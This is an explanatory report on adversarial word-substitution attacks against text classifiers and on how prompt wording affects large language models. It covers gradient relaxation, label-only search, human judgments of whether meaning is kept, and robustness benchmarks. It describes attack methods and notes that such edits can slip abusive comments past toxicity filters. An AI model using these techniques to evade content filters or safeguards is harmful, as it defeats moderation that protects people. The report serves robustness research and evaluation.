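Gradient descent makes small changes to numbers, but an attacker can't change "good" into "great" in small steps, because there are no words in between. Continuous relaxation avoids this problem by searching over probabilities. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give every subword in the vocabulary a score at every position in the text, which makes 600,000 scores for a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000 subwords. A softmax function turns the scores at each position into probabilities, and gradient descent adjusts the scores until texts drawn from those probabilities tend to mislead the model.

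Drawing a single token is an abrupt choice with no useful gradient. The attack therefore replaces it with a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax. If θⱼ is the score of token j, gⱼ is random noise and T is a temperature, the token gets the weight

π̃ⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T).

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding noise of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3 changes the scores to 2.2, 2.5 and −0.3, so the second token now has the highest score. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 41%, 56% and 3%. At 0.1, they are 5%, 95% and almost 0%, which is close to choosing only the second token. The model receives the average of the three tokens' vectors, using these weights.

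The attack minimises the sum of three terms. The first measures how far the target model is from a wrong answer and falls to zero once the model is wrong by a set margin. The second is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. The third is one minus the BERTScore similarity to the original. The last two are penalties rather than hard constraints, so a large enough drop in the first term can outweigh a loss of similarity.

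A low total doesn't guarantee that a real text will work, because the optimisation used blends of word vectors and the attack has to replace each blend with one token. It also draws each token independently, so if "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both good options, it might draw "New Angeles". Guo and colleagues therefore draw text after text and query the model with each until one succeeds or they reach a limit. They check only whether the model is wrong, though they note that one could also reject unnatural texts at this stage.

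The gradient-based attack lowered a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, and an IMDB classifier's from 93.0% to 3.0%. The paper compares the news result with that of BERT-Attack, which left 10.6% accuracy on the same dataset. The two attacks differ in their candidate replacements, constraints and search methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gradients helped. The gradient-based attack can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, because the number of positions is fixed.

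SemAttack uses a different relaxation that keeps to a list of allowed words. Wang and colleagues add an adjustment to each word vector and use gradient descent to find small adjustments that mislead the model. After each step, the attack replaces every adjusted vector with the nearest vector of an allowed word, which leaves most words unchanged. Every text it tests therefore contains only allowed words, although the nearest allowed word may be some distance from the point that the optimisation found.

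### Searching with labels only

The label-only attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, described in the first section, starts from a heavily edited text that the model already misclassifies and restores original words. It first restores the words that most increase the text's similarity to the original, and stops when the next restoration would make the model's prediction correct again.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TextHacker*, start in a similar way but also learn from the restorations and replacements that fail. Changing a word in an adversarial example often turns the model's answer back to the correct one, which is evidence that the word mattered. TextHacker records this evidence in a table with a weight for every candidate at every position. All the weights start at zero. When it changes an old word to a new one, it updates them by a fixed reward r:

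| Model's answer after the change | New word | Old word | Position as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still wrong | +r | −2r | −r |
| Correct again | −r | +2r | +r |

Suppose r is 1 and the adversarial example is "The storyline is thin, but the acting is wondrous". If changing "wondrous" back to "wonderful" makes the model right again, TextHacker rejects the change and raises that position's weight to 1. If changing "storyline" to "narrative" leaves the model wrong, it accepts the change and lowers that position's weight to −1. TextHacker picks positions with low weights more often, so it would now pick the "narrative" position about 2.7 times as often as the "wondrous" one. This helps it find words it can restore while keeping the model wrong.

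TextHacker also keeps a population of texts and combines them, using the weights to choose between the parents' words. It prioritizes the texts with the fewest changed words. The results below are for BERT classifiers, with the same query budget for every attack. The first number is the success rate and the second is the share of words changed.

| Attack | What it sees | News articles | IMDB reviews | Short film reviews |
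|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Scores | 40.5%, 13.4% | 50.9%, 5.0% | 65.6%, 10.9% |
| Particle swarm | Scores | 45.8%, 12.1% | 60.3%, 3.7% | 74.4%, 10.7% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | Labels | 54.7%, 13.4% | 77.0%, 4.8% | 65.8%, 11.4% |
| TextHacker | Labels | 63.2%, 11.9% | 81.5%, 3.4% | 73.1%, 11.4% |

Attacks with less information often did better, probably because of the limit on queries. Genetic and particle-swarm searches use many queries to build up their edits, and on long texts they can run out before the label changes. An attack that begins by replacing many words at random often changes the label almost at once and can use its remaining queries to bring the text back closer to the original. Particle-swarm search did slightly better on the short reviews, where it needs fewer queries. Yu and colleagues didn't include TextFooler or any other attack that ranks words by confidence,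 so the table doesn't show that labels are as useful as scores.

### Comparing search methods fairly

Comparing search methods requires keeping everything else the same. Yoo and colleagues did this with three fixed combinations of candidates and constraints, which they call search spaces. Their candidates came from counter-fitted vectors, HowNet or WordNet. They attacked BERT and a recurrent network on sentiment classification, and BERT on entailment.

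The table gives their results for BERT with WordNet candidates. The constraints required the same part of speech and a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search method | Short film reviews: success | Queries | Yelp reviews: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.4% | 24 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Ranking by gradient | 53.4% | 24 | 53.7% | 94 |
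| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Ranking as in PWWS | 58.2% | 71 | 58.2% | 395 |
| Greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam, width 8 | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Beam search did as well as the genetic and particle-swarm methods on the short reviews, with far fewer queries. Across all 15 combinations of model, set of texts and search space, particle-swarm search succeeded on average only 1.2 percentage points more often than beam search, but used roughly six times as many queries. The genetic algorithm beat beam search in one of the 15 combinations.

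The best choice therefore depends on the length of the text and the number of queries available. On the film and Yelp reviews, ranking the words succeeded most often when few queries were allowed, but greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for longer ones, unless the number of queries doesn't matter. Morris and colleagues also compared greedy and genetic search under the same constraints.

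Simple searches may do well because an edit tends to help less once the attack has made others. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on models such as BERT may approximately have this property, called submodularity. If it held exactly and no edit ever lowered the attack's score, a greedy search for a fixed number of edits would achieve at least 63% of the largest possible rise in that score. The label might still not change, and real models can violate both conditions.

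The choice of search space often mattered more than the search method. On the short film reviews, beam search, the best method, succeeded 21.8% of the time with counter-fitted vectors, while replacing words in random order, the worst method, succeeded 48.8% of the time with HowNet. Comparing search methods across different search spaces can therefore be misleading.

This is why comparing attacks with different constraints is misleading. If one attack's constraints allow every text that another's allow, and more, a perfect search would succeed at least as often under the looser constraints. Yoo and colleagues criticise the TextFooler paper for comparing its results with those of Alzantot and colleagues, because the two attacks used different constraints.

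Review length also distorts that comparison. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed 5.1% of the words in IMDB reviews, compared with 14.7% for the genetic attack. But Alzantot and colleagues limited the reviews to 100 words, while those in the TextFooler paper averaged 215. TextFooler therefore changed an average of about 11 words per review and the genetic attack at most 15, so the relative difference is much smaller.

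Reported success rates for the same attack can differ widely. HotFlip found adversarial examples for only 2% of reviews in its original paper, but Wang and colleagues report a 71.5% success rate for it against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, with 14.9% of the words changed. The two tests used different target models, texts and numbers of edits. The BERT classifier also got 29.4% of the texts wrong before the attack, and Wang and colleagues' definition of success doesn't exclude these. If the 71.5% includes them, the success rate as defined in this report would be about 60%.

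## Whether human readers agree that the meaning was kept

The success rates in the previous section include every edited text that passed an attack's automatic filters. Human readers in studies rejected many such texts. People accept far fewer edits when asked whether two texts mean the same thing than when asked only whether a review is positive.

Most of the papers that introduced the attacks relied on very few readers. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, counted two for TextFooler, three each for BAE and BERT-Attack, and 20 for the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

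### Asking whether the meaning is the same

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler against BERT, and the genetic attack against a recurrent network. For each attack and review dataset, they randomly picked 100 successful examples and had ten crowd workers rate each one. The workers saw the original and edited text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

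Morris and colleagues proposed counting an edit as meaning-preserving if its average rating is at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler scored higher because it also checks the similarity of whole sentences.

An average of 3.28 is close to the scale's midpoint, "not sure", but many workers had a definite opinion and disagreed with each other. Typically, only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer. The average also doesn't show how many examples were valid. An average of 3.25 could mean that half of the examples scored 4.5 and passed while the other half scored 2 and failed, or that every example scored 3.25 and none passed.

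The wording of the question was deliberate. Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, offers a ready-made form that asks how similar two sentences are. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. An attack that changes "The acting is wonderful" to "The acting is dreadful" could therefore score well on that form.

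In a separate task, workers saw one short film review at a time and guessed whether it was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They correctly flagged 57% of the altered reviews as altered, and mistakenly flagged 18.6% of the real ones.

### Raising the thresholds

Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler adds the grammar checker LanguageTool and raises the similarity thresholds for words and sentences. To set the word threshold, they showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning, then chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9. Using that word threshold, they generated examples at five sentence thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99. They chose 0.98 because raters agreed, on average, that those examples kept the meaning.

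Morris and colleagues' sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98 isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's original 0.878, because they used a BERT-based encoder trained on similarity ratings, while TextFooler uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder.

The average rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18 on short film reviews, from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB reviews, and from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp reviews. Workers' accuracy at telling real reviews from altered ones fell to 58.8%, and the attack's success rate fell much further. The last three rows of the table show the results when Morris and colleagues removed one constraint from the strict version.

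| Version of the attack | Short film reviews | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| Strict version | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Strict, without the grammar checker | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% |
| Strict, without the sentence threshold | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% |
| Strict, without the word threshold | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% |

The word threshold reduced the attack's success rate the most. Without it, the attack succeeded slightly more often on IMDB reviews than the original TextFooler, which still required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the old and new words. IMDB reviews are long, so one bad word barely lowers the similarity between the original and edited texts. The grammar checker had little effect on the success rate, although LanguageTool had found more errors after the edit than before it in half of the original TextFooler's examples. Most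 replacements that break the grammar probably also fail one of the other thresholds.

Ratings may have risen partly because the strict version edits less. On short film reviews, it changed 11.1% of the words, while the original changed 18.9%. Tran, who used a language model as the judge, reports edit distance alongside the results because a high rate of "same meaning" verdicts is weak evidence if the texts hardly changed.

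Morris and colleagues also tested whether TextFooler's high published success rate came from its search or from its constraints. They ran TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic search on the same short film reviews, each under both sets of constraints.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| Original | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
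| Strict | Greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Changing the constraints made a difference of more than 80 points, while changing the search made a difference of at most four. The genetic search was slightly better in both cases, although Jin and colleagues' comparison had suggested the opposite. The small gap between the searches is weak evidence that one is better, since the paper elsewhere reports a success rate of 86.6% instead of 91.1% for the original TextFooler on these reviews.

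Invalid examples can also harm models trained on them, because researchers usually give them the original text's label. When Morris and colleagues attacked the 9,595 short film reviews in a training set, the original TextFooler produced 7,382 examples and the strict version produced 825. They added each set to the training data and retrained BERT five times. The original TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the strict version's raised it slightly. Quality may not be the only reason, because the sets differ so much in size. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement, but robustness varied a lot from run to run, and Morris and colleagues suggest the earlier result may have come from training only one model on each set.

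### Judging one replacement at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, had readers judge single replacements. They ran four attacks on BERT classifiers of news articles and Yelp reviews and collected 100 replacements from each. Ten workers saw each pair of words without the surrounding text and rated whether "replacing the first word with the second word preserves the meaning of the sentence". For another 100 replacements per attack, five workers saw an 11-word fragment before and after the change and rated whether it kept its meaning. Both scales ran from 1 to 7, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

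Workers can misunderstand even a question about meaning. In a trial run, many agreed that swapping "good" and "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added an example and a note to explain the difference between fitting a sentence and preserving its meaning.

| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context | Estimated share of valid examples |
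|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

PWWS lost the most when readers saw the context, which fits the finding that it often picks synonyms for the wrong sense.

The last column is a calculation. Hauser and colleagues call an example valid only if every replacement in it is valid. Let p be the share of replacements that readers accept and qᵢ the share of an attack's examples that contain exactly i replacements. If readers accept each replacement independently of the others, the share of valid examples is

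Σᵢ qᵢ pⁱ.

For TextFooler, p is 0.24, so an example with one replacement is valid 24% of the time, one with two replacements 5.8% of the time, and one with three 1.4%. If a tenth of the examples have one replacement, a tenth have two and the rest have three, the overall share of valid examples is 0.1 × 24% + 0.1 × 5.8% + 0.8 × 1.4%, or about 4%.

The paper's headline claim that 96% to 99% of the adversarial examples don't preserve meaning comes from this estimate. Hauser and colleagues think the true share is even higher, because readers are probably less willing to accept a text with several changes even if each one seems acceptable. But good replacements may also cluster in certain texts, in which case more examples would be valid than estimated. If readers accepted 48% of the replacements in half of the texts and none in the other half, p would still be 0.24, but 11.5% of the examples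 with two replacements would be valid instead of 5.8%. The sample of 100 replacements is also small, so a measured 24% is compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 32%.

The estimate therefore supports saying "few", but not giving a precise percentage. It also covers only meaning, and readers might decide that every replacement in a hostile review changes its meaning yet still have no doubt that the review is hostile.

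### Asking only about the label

For *TCAB*, the benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, workers saw only the edited text and rated how positive or how toxic it was from 1 to 5. Five workers rated each of 5,581 examples, and the label counted as preserved if their median rating was on the correct side of 3. Overall, 67.6% of the examples kept their label, with about 81% for toxic comments and between 48% and 52% for sentiment.

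The tasks probably differ because an abusive comment often contains several insults, so replacing one leaves the others, while a short review may depend on a single adjective. For example, one attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic".

However, the figures for sentiment are probably too low. The paper reports no ratings of unedited texts, so it isn't clear how often the workers would have agreed with the original labels. VIPER, one of the character-level attacks among the 12, replaces letters with lookalikes. That shouldn't turn praise into criticism, yet only 35% of its IMDB reviews kept their label. Some of the loss must come from the scoring rule, which counts a median of 3 as a changed label for positive and negative texts, or from disagreements about the originals.

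Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers and showed both the original and the edited texts to 378 people, who labeled each text as positive or negative. The participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the edited ones.

| Attack | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|
| IGA (genetic) | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov (greedy) | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
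| Faster version of the Alzantot attack | 84.2% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |

Four of the attacks did about as well as the original texts. BAE and CLARE, which fill blanks with a masked language model, did little better than random guessing.

In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants mislabelled 28.1% of the attacked texts and 11.2% of the originals. The difference, about 17 percentage points, is a better estimate of how often the attacks changed people's understanding than the 28.1% that Dyrmishi and colleagues give.

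In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) measured what they call semantic similarity by comparing sentiment. Their attack first rewrites a few words of a review without trying to keep its meaning. It then looks for a single synonym replacement that changes the classifier's answer on the new review. Three annotators rated the sentiment of each text before and after that replacement. The two versions counted as having the same meaning if both were positive or both were negative.

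On this measure, 85% of the original reviews and 71% of the rewritten ones kept their meaning. The annotators also rated how likely each text was to be unaltered, and the originals scored 3.87 out of 5 and the rewritten reviews 3.63. One of the attack's replacements changed a filmmaker's "major career" to a "major quarry". A reader could easily rate both versions as positive even though their meanings differ.

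Results for TextFooler show how much depends on the question.

| Study | What readers saw | What they had to judge | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Both texts | Whether the changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | A fragment before and after one replacement | Whether the change preserves the meaning | 24% of replacements accepted |
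| *TCAB* | The edited text | How positive or toxic it is | 41–54% of sentiment labels and 74–82% of toxicity labels kept |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | The edited text | Whether it is positive or negative | 85.9% labelled correctly |

The studies also used different texts and target models, so the wording of the question doesn't explain all of the variation. But depending on the study, TextFooler's examples could be called mostly valid or mostly invalid.

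### Newer studies

The human studies since 2025 mostly cover other kinds of edit or a narrow set of texts. The closest to the older work is the evaluation of BeamAttack, which replaces and deletes words. Judges in a 2024 competition classed only 7% of its examples as keeping the meaning, 63% as changing it and 30% as nonsense. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* suggests that the masked language model caused many of the changes in meaning and that deletions caused much of the nonsense.

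By contrast, an automatic similarity measure gave the attack's examples against a RoBERTa classifier an average score of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, for the same kind of text (short claims for fact-checking). Almost all the examples the judges read came from attacks on this classifier, which had extra training against adversarial examples. An attack may need more damaging edits to fool it, so the 7% figure may be lower than it would be for an ordinary classifier.

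*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) uses human ratings to decide which ways of rewriting a text are acceptable. Three annotators rated 100 pairs of texts for each of eight methods, including paraphrase and translation. They scored the fluency of each rewrite and how well it preserved the meaning while making the intended change. To be accepted, a method needed an average of at least 3 out of 5. TextFooler's 3.28 would have met that threshold, though its raters answered a different question. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that such ratings are only indirect evidence that the correct label stays the same.

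A more direct method is to have people do the task themselves. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), a study of reading comprehension, had annotators answer a question from an edited passage, or leave the answer blank if the passage didn't contain one. This tests whether the passage still supports the correct answer, without asking anyone to compare two texts. People had made the edits naturally, so the results are weak evidence about edits chosen to fool a model.

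The question raters are asked can also be too easy. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 people rated how realistic a rewritten statement was, given a short summary of the events. The rewritten statements seemed as realistic as the originals, and the researchers took this as evidence that the meaning hadn't changed much. But a rewritten statement could contradict the original on any detail missing from the summary and still seem realistic.

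### Correcting the success rate

A study that reports both an attack's success rate and the share of valid examples supplies what is needed for a corrected rate:

corrected success rate = raw success rate × share of valid examples.

In the ten-text example from the first section, this gives 75% × 4/6 = 50%. Hauser and colleagues report a raw rate of 85.0% for TextFooler on news articles. 4% of the examples were valid, so the corrected rate is 3.4%. For BAE, the raw rate was 14.3% and 1% of the examples were valid, so the corrected rate is 0.14%.

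The corrected rates are much higher if the edits only have to preserve the label. The next table uses the TCAB figures for TextFooler, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Texts | Raw success rate | Label kept | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 94% | 43% | 40% |
| IMDB reviews | 51% | 41% | 21% |
| Tweets about climate change | 92% | 54% | 50% |
| Comments on Wikipedia talk pages | 82% | 74% | 61% |
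| Tweets from a hate-speech collection | 83% | 82% | 68% |
| Comments on news sites | 98% | 80% | 78% |

By the raw rates, TextFooler is almost as effective on short film reviews as on news comments, but after the correction it is only about half as effective. The corrected rates for sentiment may be too low, for the reasons given above, and each share in the third column comes from at most about 90 examples.

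The average ratings from Morris and colleagues can't be used to correct TextFooler's 86.6% on short film reviews, because the correction requires the share of valid examples, which an average rating doesn't provide.

### Filtering afterwards or searching strictly

A corrected rate is only a lower bound on the share of texts that have a valid adversarial example, because an attack stops at the first edit that changes the model's prediction and doesn't search for one that keeps the meaning better.

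Suppose an attack with loose constraints succeeds on 80 of 100 reviews, but readers judge that only eight of the edited reviews keep their meaning. The corrected success rate is 8%. For some of the other 72 reviews, a different edit might have changed the model's prediction and kept the meaning. If 20 of them have such an edit, an attack that rejected meaning-changing edits during the search could reach 28%.

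Morris and colleagues give an example of this. A critic wrote that a film had "some clever bits" but was only partly satisfying. The original TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", which changed BERT's classification from negative to positive. Someone who filtered that result afterwards would presumably reject it and record a failed attack. The strict version rejected "smithereens" during the search and found that "traits" also changed the classification. "Some clever traits" is still a little odd, but it is much closer to what the critic wrote.

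A strict search gives only a lower bound too, even if readers accept everything it finds. Its thresholds also reject good edits, and Hauser and colleagues criticise Morris and colleagues' thresholds for this reason. Many replacements that their readers accepted had lower similarity scores. They therefore tried a range of settings for TextFooler:

| Minimum for words | Minimum for sentences | News articles | Yelp reviews |
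|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the previous step | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, compared with the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, compared with the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The first row shows the attack as Hauser and colleagues first ran it. With the same thresholds, comparing the edited text with the original instead of with the previous step removed more than two thirds of the successes on news articles.

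Hauser and colleagues take such results as evidence that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest. Morris and colleagues also conclude that models are relatively robust to the synonym attacks of the time once the edits have to preserve meaning and grammar. Both conclusions are reasonable for those attacks, but a low success rate under strict constraints can also mean that the attack had almost no replacements to try. When Hauser and colleagues required BAE's replacements to have a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original word, its success rate on news articles fell from 14.3% to 0.3%. They explain that hardly any of BERT's suggestions met both this condition and the sentence threshold. The drop therefore reflects poor candidates and is almost no evidence of how the target model would handle good synonyms.

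### What an attacker can do with the remaining examples

The strict TextFooler still succeeded on 5% to 15% of the texts across five collections, including roughly one in ten short film reviews, and readers on average agreed, or very nearly agreed, that its edited reviews kept their meaning. Someone studying why a classifier fails may learn more from these examples than from a larger set full of nonsense. Hauser and colleagues similarly argue that a success rate of 10–20% with valid examples and a good analysis would be worth more than one of 80–90% without them.

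Many attackers also don't need to keep the exact meaning. To get abuse past a filter, they only need the target to still find the comment abusive. In a TCAB example, an attack replaced "moron" with "cretin" in a comment that also called people fools, and the classifier changed its label to non-toxic, although the new word is still an insult with only a slightly different meaning. If only the abusive label matters, the relevant figures are TextFooler's corrected rates of 61% to 78% on abusive comments, at least for the BERT-era classifiers in that benchmark.

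Whether an edit has to look natural is more controversial. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues identified 60.3% of the edited texts as computer-altered. The researchers argue that such texts aren't a real threat when people will read them, because readers who suspect an alteration won't believe the message. This is convincing for fake news. In their example, an attack put the name "Donald Hobo" into a false story, which would give the edit away to most readers. But an abusive message can hurt someone who suspects it was edited. The participants also knew that a program might have replaced some of the words, and half of the texts they saw in that part of the study had been through an attack, so people who aren't expecting edits would probably notice fewer.

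## Token edits and large language models

Most of the models discussed so far did one task and returned a label. A large language model performs the task described in its prompt and replies in ordinary text. An attacker can therefore edit the instruction as well as the text it applies to. Failures are also harder to define, and an answer may change for reasons unrelated to the edit.

### Editing the instruction or the data

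In the prompt "Is this review positive or negative? The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful.", the question is the instruction and the review is the data. The reviewer can replace "wonderful" with "marvellous", but only the prompt writer can replace "positive" with "favourable".

Edits to the data test whether an outsider could fool the system, while edits to the instruction mostly test how reliable the system is for its own users, who can't know which of several equivalent wordings will work best. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who alters other people's instructions, either by breaking into the server or as an insider with access to it. But an attacker with that much control could rewrite the whole instruction, and would only need synonyms if someone were checking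 the prompts.

Attackers also edit the tokens of harmful requests to get them past a model's safety measures, which is a large subject of its own.

### Answers that change by chance

An edit to a prompt can change the wording of a model's reply without changing its content. If the edit replaces "positive" with "favourable" in a question about a review, the model might answer "Favourable", and a program that looks for "positive" would count this as a mistake. Researchers try to avoid such errors by asking for the letter of a multiple-choice answer in a fixed format, or by running the code that a model writes. Some compare the text of the replies, but two correct replies can share very few words.

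The same prompt can produce different outputs because language models usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen 2.5-72B grade answers to school science questions ten times each. All ten runs agreed on 85.6% of the answers when the only grades were "correct" and "incorrect", and on 54% when there were five possible grades. The answers were the same in every run, so an experiment that edited them and graded each version once would have shown many changed grades even if the edits had no effect.

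Searching for edits makes this problem much worse. Suppose a model mislabels the review above on 2% of runs, however it is worded. An attacker tries 200 versions, using 50 synonyms for each of four words, and runs each version once. The probability of at least one wrong label is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The attack would almost always appear to succeed, although none of the synonyms did anything.

The control is to run the unedited prompt as many times as the attack queried the model. In this example, 200 runs of the original review would also produce at least one wrong label 98% of the time. Researchers also need to rerun the edited prompt, because the search picked it after a single bad result. If it fails on 12 of 20 new runs and the original fails on none, the edit probably matters. If neither fails, the search probably found a chance error.

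Setting the model's temperature to 0 removes most of this variation, because the model then always chooses the most probable token. Even then, commercial services don't always return identical answers, so the control is still useful.

### Random edits and searched edits

Random edits measure the average case, which is how often the model fails on a typical edit. Searched edits measure the worst case, which is whether any allowed edit makes it fail. Let E(x) be the set of allowed edited versions of a text x, and let fail(x′) be 1 if the model fails on version x′ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

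average case = (1/|E(x)|) Σ fail(x′), and worst case = max fail(x′),

where both run over every x′ in E(x).

Accuracy under random replacement can be very different from accuracy under attack. Suppose the model is deterministic and fails on four of the 200 versions of the review. A random synonym makes it fail 2% of the time, but a search that tries all 200 versions always finds a failure. If every review were like this one, the model's accuracy would be 98% under random replacement and 0% under attack. A real search tries only some of the versions, so it can miss failures and overestimate the model's worst-case accuracy.

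The average case is more relevant to ordinary users, who don't choose their words to cause errors. The worst case matters when someone gains from a wrong answer and can keep trying.

### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench to measure how much a model's results depend on the wording of its prompts. They edited the questions in six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, without searching for edits that would lower the models' scores. They tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.5 at a temperature of 0 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

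Most of the "word-level" edits change spelling or spacing, and the only token edit among them is the deletion of stop words. The closest edit to word replacement is in the paraphrasing group, where GPT-4o rewrote questions with different vocabulary. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original questions and how many percentage points it lost after four of the edits, with negative numbers indicating gains.

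| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Extra spaces | Stop words deleted | Vocabulary changed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 9.4 | 6.2 | −2.7 |

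Romanou and colleagues summarise each group of edits by its most damaging edit, so Claude's word-level loss of 6.5 points comes from extra spaces, and GPT-5's loss of 9.3 points comes from typos, at a setting that gives each word a 50% chance of an error. Neither number measures the effect of synonyms. The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, seems to come from adding quotation marks before and after the prompt, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points.

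These summaries fall between the average and the worst case because they are based on the worst edit for the whole test, not for each question. If typos made a model answer half of the questions wrongly and extra spaces did the same to the other half, each edit alone would lower accuracy to 50%. An attacker who could choose between them for each question would lower it to 0%.

Changing the vocabulary did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be more robust to natural rewording, but also that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by using more standard language. Three experts gave about 98% of its paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 for quality. The result is therefore encouraging for good replacements, but it may not hold for the odd synonyms that attacks often choose.

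GPT-5's loss of 4.8 points is harder to explain. Each version of a question was run only once, so there is no proper control for chance. Adding spaces or blank lines around the prompt is a rough substitute, since it leaves the question's wording alone. It changed GPT-5's accuracy by less than a point, which suggests the larger loss isn't just noise. But GPT-5's results varied a lot between the six tests. For its most damaging kind of paraphrase, the average loss was 5.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.4.

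Deleting stop words lowered every model's score by more than four points, but it is a drastic edit. It could turn "What is the capital of France?" into something like "capital France?", which most people can still answer but is not natural English.

Some edits may also have changed the correct answer. Romanou and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 2,400 questions with typos, deleted stop words, or split or merged words, and it found only five that had lost information needed for the original answer. Three experts judged 840 such questions and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. If GPT-5 accepted nearly all of those 840 questions too, the experts rejected about 6% of them, which would be enough to explain part of the lost accuracy.

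Claude lost slightly less accuracy when it reasoned step by step. Typos, extra spaces and deleted stop words lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.79 points without written reasoning and 2.38 points with it. Both losses are well below the average of 5.1 points for the same three edits in the table. Claude's accuracy on the original questions was much higher in this analysis than in the table, at 92.0% without reasoning, possibly because the analysis left out questions where a program couldn't extract an answer from the reply. Some of the loss in the table may therefore come from badly formatted replies, although the two analyses may also weight the six tests differently.

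### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. If pᵢ is the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly, the total variance is

Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first part is large when some questions are consistently easier than others. The second is large when the model gets the same question right in some wordings and wrong in others.

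If a model always gets five of ten questions right, always gets two wrong, and gets the other three right in half of their versions, its overall accuracy is 65% and the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The three inconsistent questions contribute 3 × 0.25/10 = 0.075 to the second part, which is 33% of the total variance.

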